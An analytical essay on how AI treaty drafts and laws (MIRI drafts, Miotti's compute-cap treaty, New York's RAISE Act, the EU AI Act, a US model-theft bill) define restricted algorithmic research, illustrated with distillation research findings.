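The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. In return, they promised to negotiate towards disarmament and to help others use nuclear energy peacefully. Many other members complain that the five have not kept the first promise. A purely diffusion-focused agreement on AI would have the same problem, because leading companies could go on improving their models while everyone else lost the research that might help them catch up.

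Pilz and colleagues note that where AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead may bring in most of the profits. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because its size lets it offer lower prices or its product has become the standard.

Restricting diffusion also blocks good uses. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* to existing strategies for controlling which AI systems developers build and how they spread. They add that such strategies become less feasible as the number of developers grows. The history of encryption suggests what might be lost. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive eventually undid these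 restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

One way to answer the complaint that leaders are pulling away is to restrict them as well. The MIRI draft does this, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead as a result. A frontier-raising definition without any restriction on diffusion would favour followers even more, since they could catch up while leaders could not advance. An agreement needs the support of both groups, and followers would like that arrangement much better than leaders would.

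A second reply is that people can benefit from a model without being able to train one. Under the draft, a hospital in a country with no AI industry could keep using existing models. It would still depend on a foreign company unless it had access to a good enough open-weight model, and it would miss out on the cheaper and better models that the restricted research might have produced.

The restriction could also be narrower. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, mainly the ability to automate AI research, and encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Countries outside the project would then have less reason to race, because they would already have many of the benefits of advanced AI.

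Restricting models by their dangerous capabilities is attractive for finished models, but this approach is harder to apply to research. A cheaper way to train a weather-forecasting model may also be a cheaper way to train one that designs pathogens. Forethought recognises the related difficulty that third parties might modify a permitted model until it has a prohibited capability. A diffusion-focused clause can name the capabilities it is meant to prevent, but where a method is general, the clause will restrict its harmless uses too.

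### Whether slowing the leaders is enough

A separate restriction on diffusion may be unnecessary because followers depend on leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for companies with less compute to keep up. They can discover better methods themselves, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could take them past the frontier. The essay gives reasons to doubt that these companies innovate faster than the leaders, since large experiments are expensive and many of the most important recent methods came from OpenAI and Google.

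If that is right, stopping the leaders would also cut off much of the supply of new methods and better teacher models, leaving little new to copy. This is a strong argument when the concern is capabilities that do not exist yet. A drafter who fears only those could reasonably leave diffusion unrestricted, as long as the frontier-raising definition worked.

A frontier-raising definition does much less to limit the spread of capabilities that leaders have already reached. Their existing models would still be in use, so followers could keep training on the outputs, and researchers could keep looking for cheaper ways to reproduce what the models do. The leaders' standstill would even help followers in one respect, because they could take as long as they liked to copy a model that no longer changes.

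Some evidence suggests that copying the leaders' methods takes significant time and money. The same Epoch AI essay reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy finished methods. Restricting the leaders might therefore slow the companies behind them somewhat. But experiments to reproduce a known capability more cheaply are still research, and a frontier-raising definition that compares models with the best existing one would allow them.

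### Adapting instead of restricting

A more fundamental objection is that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread rather than try to prevent that spread. Toner accepts that AI could help bad actors carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks indefinite nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She would have governments prepare during what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. They could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help power companies improve their cybersecurity.

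Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect very capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nonproliferation is brittle, because a single discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, and a society that had relied on it would have no other defences ready.

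Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of software security. Automated tools have long been far better than any unaided person at finding flaws in programs, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders had them too, along with better access to their own systems, so the tools became mainly defensive. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

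The comparison may not hold for biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so greatly that even defenders with better models could struggle. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, manufacture and give to people. Adaptation also requires competent governments, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US federal government has done little so far.

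Toner says that her argument does not apply to frontier targets or to the risk of AI taking over, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore counts against indefinite diffusion-focused restrictions but does little to weaken the case for a frontier-raising definition.

Temporary restrictions on diffusion fit her strategy quite well, since she supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability and so lengthen the buffer. Suppose that a leader first reaches a dangerous capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the attackers a government fears could use at most 10²³. The compute required has to fall a thousandfold before they can reach it, which takes 3 years if it falls tenfold each year. If restricting research slowed the fall to threefold a year, the buffer would last 6.3 years.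 This assumes that the attackers have to train the model themselves. If someone released or leaked a model with the capability, the buffer would end that day.

The two definitions affect defenders differently. If the frontier keeps advancing while diffusion slows, defenders with access to the best models can look for weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. If the frontier stops but diffusion continues, that advantage shrinks as everyone else catches up, but defenders can prepare for a fixed set of dangers instead of starting again with each new model.

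The aim also affects how long a restriction should last. A diffusion-focused restriction on a particular capability could end when the relevant defences are in place, for example when hospitals have the vaccines or power companies have repaired their systems. A frontier-raising restriction meant to prevent an uncontrollable system has to last until people know how to build such a system safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

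## Wording the clause: what existing drafts cover

Whichever danger the parties have in mind, they need wording that a research group can apply to its own plans. The published drafts differ considerably in how much research they would stop, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a university group has an open-weight model that took 10²³ FLOP to train, far below the best existing models. Known methods can train a student model to match it with 10²² FLOP. The group wants to reduce this to 10²¹ FLOP by finding a better way to choose which of the original model's answers to train on. At best, the resulting model will be about as good as one that anyone can already download.

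### Capability or cost

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either reduces the computational resources, data, time or cost required to develop advanced AI systems, or brings "an improvement in artificial intelligence capabilities".

These two results correspond roughly to the diffusion-focused and frontier-raising aims, and because "or" joins them, an advance needs only one to qualify. Both are also broader than the tests set out earlier. A method whose only benefit is saving a week would count as reducing the time required, and one that slightly improves a poor model would count as improving capabilities, even if far better models exist.

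The university project would count as an algorithmic improvement if its model is an "advanced" system. Miotti doesn't define "advanced" but defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can build systems above 10²¹ FLOP. By that standard, a model of 10²³ FLOP is advanced.

The label has no consequences for the group, though, because the treaty does not ban algorithmic improvement. Miotti instead responds to algorithmic progress by lowering the compute limits. The treaty sets a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and a Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP. Developers and users above the Danger Threshold must follow safety regulations. The parties would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the Moratorium Threshold would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP within about six years to keep pace.

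Miotti would prohibit possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as developing them. On its face this includes existing models, so nobody could lawfully use a teacher model above 10²⁴ FLOP for distillation. A drafter who followed Miotti here would have less need for a clause on distillation research, but governments would have to make people delete models they had already downloaded.

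### Efficiency of "development, deployment, or use"

The website If Anyone Builds It has a draft treaty to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This draft does restrict research. The first category it restricts is improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use".

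The university project falls under this wording because it makes development more efficient. The clause sets no minimum improvement, so a saving of 1% would be enough.

The words "deployment, or use" extend the clause further. If the group's method saved no training compute but produced a student half the size, which costs less to run, the entry cost, as defined earlier, and the frontier would both stay the same. Neither definition would then restrict the research, but the clause would. Much ordinary distillation research has this purpose.

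The second category covers decentralised training, in which chips in many places work on one model, and training methods optimised for "widely available or consumer hardware". This is the most purely diffusion-focused wording in any of the drafts, because it applies to methods that ordinary people could use to train a model, however poor the model is. The university group would come under this category if it tuned its method for gaming computers. A method for making models that can run, but not be trained, on a phone would come under the first category instead. The remaining categories concern chips and AI paradigms other than machine learning, and have little bearing on distillation.

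The group might object that the article's stated purpose is to prevent research that "advances the frontier of AI capabilities" or makes the treaty harder to implement, and that the group's project does neither. This objection has some legal weight, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, interpreters read a treaty's terms in the light of its object and purpose. But the group would probably lose, because the article restricts research that meets any one of its conditions, and a steady fall in training costs does make a treaty harder to implement if inspectors rely on counting chips.

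### "Significantly" and "dramatically"

Scher and colleagues have published two versions of their draft. In the commentary on one, they defend the phrase "development, deployment, or use" because algorithms for pre-training, post-training and running a model can be distinguished now, but may not separate so neatly in future systems. These categories already don't separate neatly in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016.

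The other version has a narrower clause, which restricts methods that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute that such systems need. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

This wording almost certainly allows the university project. A tenfold saving is large, but nobody thinks the model involved is close to superintelligence. The part about compute resembles a diffusion test because it is about cost, but it applies to a capability that no model has yet. It therefore suits a drafter who fears an uncontrollable system much better than one who fears misuse.

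It isn't clear how large a saving has to be to count as dramatic. Scher and colleagues give the transformer's 7.2-fold saving as an example of a dangerous jump, so that presumably qualifies. A 1.5-fold saving presumably doesn't, but five of them multiply to a saving of about 7.6-fold. If assessors judge each project separately, the narrower clause lets most ordinary yearly progress continue, even though that progress is one of the draft's main reasons for restricting research.

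The commentary is also broader than the clause. In both versions, Scher and colleagues explain there that the ban must cover any work that could make training more efficient. An assessor who relied on the commentary would therefore restrict the university project, which the article would allow. A real treaty would have to settle which text prevails.

Nobody can measure a cut in the compute needed for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much is needed now. An assessor would have to judge whether a saving on existing models would carry over to much more capable ones. In practice, the treaty's technical body would decide what "dramatically" means. Its head could move the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China,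 could each veto it.

The two versions also differ on other paradigms. The treaty accompanying the book restricts all research into them. The narrower MIRI text leaves open the possibility of restricting work on other paradigms, such as brain-inspired AI, if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

### Which methods count

The phrase "methods used to create frontier models" has a definition of its own in the MIRI draft, and it is broad. It includes:

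- model architectures and tokenizers, which split text into the units that a model processes
- optimizers and other training algorithms, including those for reinforcement learning
- parallelism strategies, meaning ways of dividing the work among many chips
- data curation and data generation.

The list is not exhaustive, and the definition includes post-training. It leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting.

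Data generation covers distillation, because the teacher model's answers are generated data. Data curation covers the university group's work of choosing among those answers. The word "frontier" in the phrase hardly narrows anything, since the definition refers to methods "used in AI development" in general. But a researcher who works only on small models could easily conclude from the phrase alone that the clause doesn't apply.

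The exception for prompting is hard to apply to distillation. Suppose a researcher discovers that a teacher model gives much better answers when asked to check its work first. That is a finding about prompting, so the definition excludes it. If the researcher then trains a student model on the better answers, the same finding becomes a method of generating data. Miotti, by contrast, cites the discovery of new prompting techniques as one reason dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

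The treaty accompanying the book relies on the phrase in its first category. The narrower MIRI clause does not use it, although the definition remains. An assessor could consult the list for guidance, but the list would not settle whether a method falls under the clause.

### What the thresholds count

The MIRI thresholds (10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training and 10²² for monitoring) apply whether or not the developer is doing research. The university group's runs would stay at or below 10²² FLOP, so only the research clause could stop them.

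Which limit applies to a student model depends on how it is initialized. If its parameters are random, the main cap applies. If it starts as a copy of a model that predates the agreement, the post-training limit applies, because the draft classes all further training of such models as post-training.

The article and its commentary conflict on post-training for models trained under the agreement. Suppose a developer trains such a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then post-trains it with another 2 × 10²³, for a total below the main cap. According to the commentary, the post-training limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, so this should be allowed. But the article as written prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP.

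The draft defines a training run as a computation that optimises a model's parameters. For distillation, the most important consequence is that the draft doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher or to generate its answers. A student model therefore counts as small if its own training run is small, even if its teacher was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Small training runs need little hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in about ten weeks.

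Drafters also need to define an operation. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations in the developer's format, whichever is higher. So the limits are not the same, even though both treaties use the figure 10²⁴.

### A list of approved techniques

Scher and colleagues add an AI Technique Whitelist for monitored runs. The technical body keeps a list of approved methods, and a training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on it. Before a run starts, the developer submits all its code and data with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check the code against the list and must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can agree in advance to small changes the developer may make during the run.

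A whitelist forbids a method until someone approves it, whereas a research clause allows a method unless someone shows that it meets the definition. With a whitelist, inspectors only have to check whether a new form of distillation is listed, rather than decide on the spot whether it is a significant or dramatic advance.

The hard part is then wording each entry. If an entry reads only "distillation", a developer could use every future improvement to the technique, including a hundredfold one. If it specifies a particular recipe, a developer might need to file a new application to change how the student weights the teacher's answers. The permission for small changes helps with individual runs, but it doesn't settle how general the technical body should make an entry.

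A whitelist also doesn't restrict small runs. The university group could develop its method in runs below 10²² FLOP, where it wouldn't need to use a listed technique. If it published the method, others could use it below that threshold too. A whitelist is therefore more useful for controlling the largest permitted models than for keeping a capability expensive, and it isn't enough on its own for either purpose.

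One of the two versions applies the whitelist to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other applies it to all runs above 10²² FLOP. The difference matters because the technical body may grant exemptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and some exempted runs may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the narrower wording, those runs could use any technique.

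### A law that named distillation

A few governments have already had to decide how to treat distilled models. None of their rules restricts research the way the treaty drafts would, but they show the difficulties of covering distillation in law.

New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, is a law on the safety of the largest models that originally covered distillation by name. It defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, or if it was distilled from such a model using more than $5 million of compute.

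Every part of that definition left something out. A developer who trained a student by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its attempts, could argue that this was not supervised learning. The student had to be smaller than its teacher, which excluded students of the same size. It also had to have similar capabilities, which excluded students that were clearly weaker but still dangerous. And because the teacher had to qualify by its own compute, the definition did not cover a student trained from another student.

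The $5 million minimum excluded far more. At the H100 speed that Scher and colleagues assume and an illustrative price of $2.50 per H100-hour, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the cap in their treaty. Such a minimum may be sensible for regulating large companies, but in a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it would exempt every student model that anyone could lawfully train.

New York lawmakers removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold when they amended the act, and took the new definition almost word for word from a California law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

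The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer trims down a large model and retrains it, the compute used to train the large model probably counts, because this modifies an earlier model. That compute probably doesn't count if the developer trains a new model from scratch on the large model's answers, even though the new model might be as capable as the trimmed one.

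### Counting the teacher's compute

The European Union avoids this problem by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or certain other kinds of output. For a distilled model, the count includes the compute used to create the teacher, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A student of a large model can therefore count as general-purpose even if its own training took little compute.

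The Act also presumes that a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. If regulators count the teacher's compute toward this threshold too, a student of one of the largest models would be presumed to pose systemic risk even if its own training took little compute.

The rule for modifying a model is different. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company's duties can therefore depend heavily on whether its project counts as distillation or modification, and a project that fine-tunes one model on another's answers is arguably both.

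Under the European way of counting, a treaty would add a teacher model's training compute to that of any student trained on its answers. DeepSeek-R1's training compute exceeded the MIRI cap, so every student of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed it too, even if the student's own training took an afternoon on one chip. Nobody could lawfully distil any of the best existing models. This would largely remove the gap between the best existing model and the best one anyone may train, but it would also ban a very common commercial practice.

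The university group would be affected less. Its teacher model was trained with 10²³ FLOP, so its student models would be legal but would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would also have to trace the source of a student model's training data, and text from the open internet now contains a great deal of model output. A workable rule would need to apply only above some minimum amount of teacher data.

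### Defining distillation by consent

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a bill before the US Congress, treats distillation as theft. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In July, the Center for Data Innovation urged Congress in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) to correct four shortcomings in the bill before advancing it.

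As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The person must also get round access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, for example from many accounts acting together. The definition excludes training that the owner permits, which the bill describes as a legitimate research method.

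The purpose is to limit diffusion, in this case to foreign rivals. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that Chinese companies use distillation to get round American export controls on AI chips. But the definition depends on the owner's consent, not on capability or cost. Distilling a weak closed model against its owner's terms therefore counts as an attack, while distilling the strongest closed model with permission does not, even if the result spreads a dangerous capability to thousands of people. The definition does not cover the university group's work, because it applies only to closed models and the group's teacher is an open-weight model.

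The Center for Data Innovation thinks the definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. In a treaty, this reliance would also let a company change what the treaty prohibits by rewriting its terms, and companies that wanted to sell distillation as a service could exempt their customers. The bill also names China as a country of concern, whereas under the MIRI draft China must be one of the two founding members.

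The bill's list of suspicious query patterns would still be useful in a diffusion-focused agreement. Investigators could use it to recognize evidence of distillation, because that evidence is the same whether or not the owner has agreed.

### Two specimen clauses

The clauses below are illustrations written to keep the two aims separate, and they do not come from any of the drafts. Both assume an agreement that caps training compute and lets people keep using existing models.

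Illustration A, a frontier-raising clause, restricts research if its results, applied in a training run that the agreement permits, would probably yield a model that exceeds the reference level by more than the margin in Annex 1. The reference level is the highest result that any existing model achieves on the Annex 1 tests. An alternative wording sets it at the highest result that any developer could achieve in a permitted training run with methods known on the date of assessment. Assessors must judge a project together with related results from the previous two years.

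The two wordings of paragraph 2 correspond to the two meanings of "frontier", and the parties would have to choose one. Secrecy makes both wordings hard to apply. Under the main wording, "any existing model" presumably includes models that companies have built but not released, and a university cannot know how good those are. Under the alternative, it is unclear whether a method that one company has discovered and kept secret counts as "known".

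Paragraph 1 depends on a forecast. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. An assessor under this clause would have to predict what a model might do before anyone had finished the method for training it. "Probably" could mean a 51% chance, or the parties might want a lower threshold for a danger they consider catastrophic.

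The tests in Annex 1 raise another difficulty. Suppose a student model is the best in the world at writing code and mediocre at everything else. If exceeding the reference level on one test is enough, the clause restricts a lot of specialised research. If only the average counts, a developer could make great progress in one dangerous skill without raising the average much. The phrase "related results" in paragraph 3 is also unclear, since it might mean work by the same group, work on the same technique, or everything that a capped training run could combine.

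Illustration B, a diffusion-focused clause, restricts research if its results would at least halve the training compute an actor needs to produce a model with a capability listed in Annex 2. Annex 2 must list only capabilities that at least one existing model has and no open-weight model has. Assessors must assume that every actor knows the method and can obtain answers from any model offered to the public, and they must not count the compute used to train a teacher model.

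The phrase "its results" is ambiguous when applied to the university group's project. The group's model is open-weight, so none of the model's capabilities could appear in Annex 2. If "results" means only what the group measured, the clause doesn't restrict the project. But a better way to choose a teacher's answers may work just as well with a teacher that has a listed capability. If "results" includes such foreseeable uses, the clause restricts the project and most other general work on distillation.

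"Halve" needs a starting point. If a company has secretly cut the compute for a capability to a tenth, a university that rediscovers the method achieves a tenfold reduction compared with what everyone else uses, but none compared with what the company uses. Unlike Illustration A, the clause also has no rule on accumulation, so four successive 1.9-fold reductions would each be allowed, even though together they would cut the compute about 13-fold.

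Paragraph 3 excludes the compute used to train a teacher but does not address the compute the teacher uses to write its answers. For a reasoning model that works at length on each answer, this could exceed the compute used for the student's whole training run. The paragraph also assumes public access to the teacher. If the owner withdraws the model during the research, a project that the clause restricted might become lawful.

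Paragraph 2 keeps the clause from restricting research on capabilities already found in models that anyone can download. But if a developer outside the agreement published even one model with a listed capability, the capability would have to come off the list, and research into reproducing it more cheaply would become lawful everywhere.

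## Testing distillation against the frontier-raising definition

A frontier-raising clause might cover some distillation research. Training a student model to imitate an existing model does not seem to raise the frontier, but developers now also use distillation to merge several models into one, and they alternate it with other kinds of training. Before exempting distillation research, a drafter has to know which of these uses produce a better model than anyone had before, and whether distillation is the reason for the improvement.

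### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the model gives "cup" a score of 4, "mug" 2 and "bucket" 0. To get the probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives about 87%, 12% and 2%.

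In ordinary training, the model sees only the word that actually came next. If that word was "cup", then "mug" counts as just as wrong as "bucket". A teacher's probabilities contain more information, because they show that "mug" would also have been a sensible choice. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the whole list. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as:

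L = −τ² Σₐ p(a) log q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Both models divide their scores by the temperature, τ, before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student learns more about the less likely words. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises. Earlier researchers often recommended higher temperatures, but Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1. They suspect this is because they repeated hardly any training data.

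### Training on text the teacher writes

Developers often can't get a teacher's full list of probabilities, especially if another company owns the teacher, so they train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for this method too, but they did not test it.

It can be hard to say where this kind of distillation ends. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer who uses answers from one of OpenAI's GPT models to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then uses the small model to produce a large dataset and trains a third model on it from scratch. GPT's answers indirectly influence the third model, but nobody could easily say how much.

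Training a student only on text that the teacher wrote also has a technical weakness, because the student doesn't learn how to carry on after its own mistakes. In a long piece of reasoning, one early mistake can lead to many more.

### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write and the teacher grade. In the version that Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe, a training step works as follows:

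1. The student writes an answer to a prompt and records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes the same answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token receives a grade, log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely.

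If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the grade is log(0.1), or about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 80%, the grade is about +0.5. Over many steps, the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's on the kind of text the student tends to write.

On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning usually gives one grade for a whole answer, while on-policy distillation gives one for every token, so the student learns from far fewer examples. For a frontier-raising definition, the source of the grade matters more. In reinforcement learning, the grade can come from checking whether the answer is right, so the model can become better than any existing one. In distillation, the grade comes from the teacher, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would get a grade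 of log(1) = 0 on every token and would stop changing.

### Why the student usually stays behind

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. A developer starting from scratch would have needed 103% of BERT's training compute to produce a model slightly worse than BERT.

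Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied the relationship between teacher and student more systematically. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, pairing teachers and students of many sizes. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on real text, where lower is better, to within about 1%. In outline it is:

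L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the brackets and exponents are positive constants. The factor g is also positive and depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. A larger student or more data shrinks the second term, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's without going below it.

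Some students in the experiments beat their teachers. These students had more parameters than their teachers, and their advantage disappeared when they trained on enough of the teacher's output. A small teacher is unlikely to be the best model in the world, so this exception probably matters little for the frontier, but it is still a reason to treat students larger than their teachers with more care.

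A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, either. Busbridge and colleagues found that, past a certain point, the student gets worse as the teacher improves, because it can no longer imitate the teacher well. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with on-policy distillation. They replaced the maths teacher of a 30-billion-parameter student with a much stronger 235-billion-parameter model from outside their own training process. The student scored 65% on a 2026 mathematics competition with the original teacher but only 52% with the stronger one, which was below the 54% it scored before any distillation. In a variant of the method, the outside teacher almost completely destroyed the student's maths ability.

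Distillation saves compute in some circumstances. Busbridge and colleagues found that it works better than ordinary training when a suitable teacher already exists, or will have other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better. If the teacher has to be trained just to make one student, ordinary training is always better.

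According to estimates in an appendix, distillation could produce a 500-million-parameter model with about three quarters of the usual compute, and a 10-billion-parameter model with about half. The appendix says these figures include the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts the main finding, so they probably apply only when the teacher's training compute is not counted.

There is also a theoretical reason why copying a model can take relatively few examples. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proves that if a simpler kind of model can reproduce the original perfectly, the number of examples needed to copy it depends only on the accuracy and confidence required, not on how hard the original was to learn. The proof doesn't show that the computation is practical. The theory measures success by agreement with the original, so a perfect copy is exactly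 as good as the original.

All of this supports an exemption much more strongly if the frontier means the best existing model than if it means the best model anyone may train under a cap. Busbridge and colleagues trained one group of 1.8-billion-parameter students using teachers with four different training budgets. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training each student took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Only the teachers trained with 10²¹ FLOP, about 2.5 times as much, produced students that performed better than they would have with ordinary training.

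If the pattern held for developers at the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, older teacher models above the cap would give them the same advantage. But the cap is over two thousand times the compute used in the experiment. The study also measured how well models predict text, and most of its models did little better than chance on harder tests of knowledge and mathematics.

### Merging specialist teachers

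Since early 2026, several developers have used distillation to combine models. They make several copies of one general model and improve each copy in a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering, mostly by reinforcement learning. They then train the original model by on-policy distillation on prompts from every field, and the copy trained in each field grades the answers to that field's prompts.

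*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced the method under the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, which used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each.

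The table compares merged students with the general models they started from and with their teachers. Ma and colleagues tested the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, and on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged six specialist models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou.

| Experiment | General model | Specialists, each in its own field | Merged student |
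|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, MiMo-V2-Flash, average of seven tests | 76.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, average of six capabilities | 70.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B, first round (general model = 0, specialists = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.937 |
| The same, second round | 0.937 | 1.030 | 0.986 |

None of these models was the best in the world, so none of the results raised the frontier. The results do show whether a student can outperform its own teachers, which is what would matter if a leading company used the method on its best models.

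The MiMo student beat the relevant specialist on five of the seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and trailed on the other two, by 0.8 and 2.2. Its average lead of 0.1 points is too small to mean much. Liang and colleagues' student beat one of its six specialists, the one for visual perception, by 1.3 points and came close to the other five.

The MiMo student scored six points higher than the general model it started from. It is probably also a better all-round model than any single specialist, since a specialist in mathematics has had no special training in software. But a company that owned all the specialists could already get nearly the same scores by sending each question to the right one. Having one merged model is more convenient, but it adds almost nothing to what the company could do on separate tasks.

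A merged model might have an advantage on tasks that need several skills at once, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for one in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. In one experiment, they distilled coding from one teacher and the use of long documents from another into a single student. The student improved at both skills, but on a test of coding with long inputs it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teachers. The students had only 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did little to tune the mix of training data, so a large company might get better results.

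Most of the improvement over the general model came from the reinforcement learning that made the specialists. Ma and colleagues themselves distinguish the stage that produces capabilities from the stage that integrates them. Distillation was still better for integrating capabilities than the alternatives they tried. On the scale in the table's third row, joint reinforcement learning in all the fields reached 0.882, and combining the specialists' parameters arithmetically reached 0.857.

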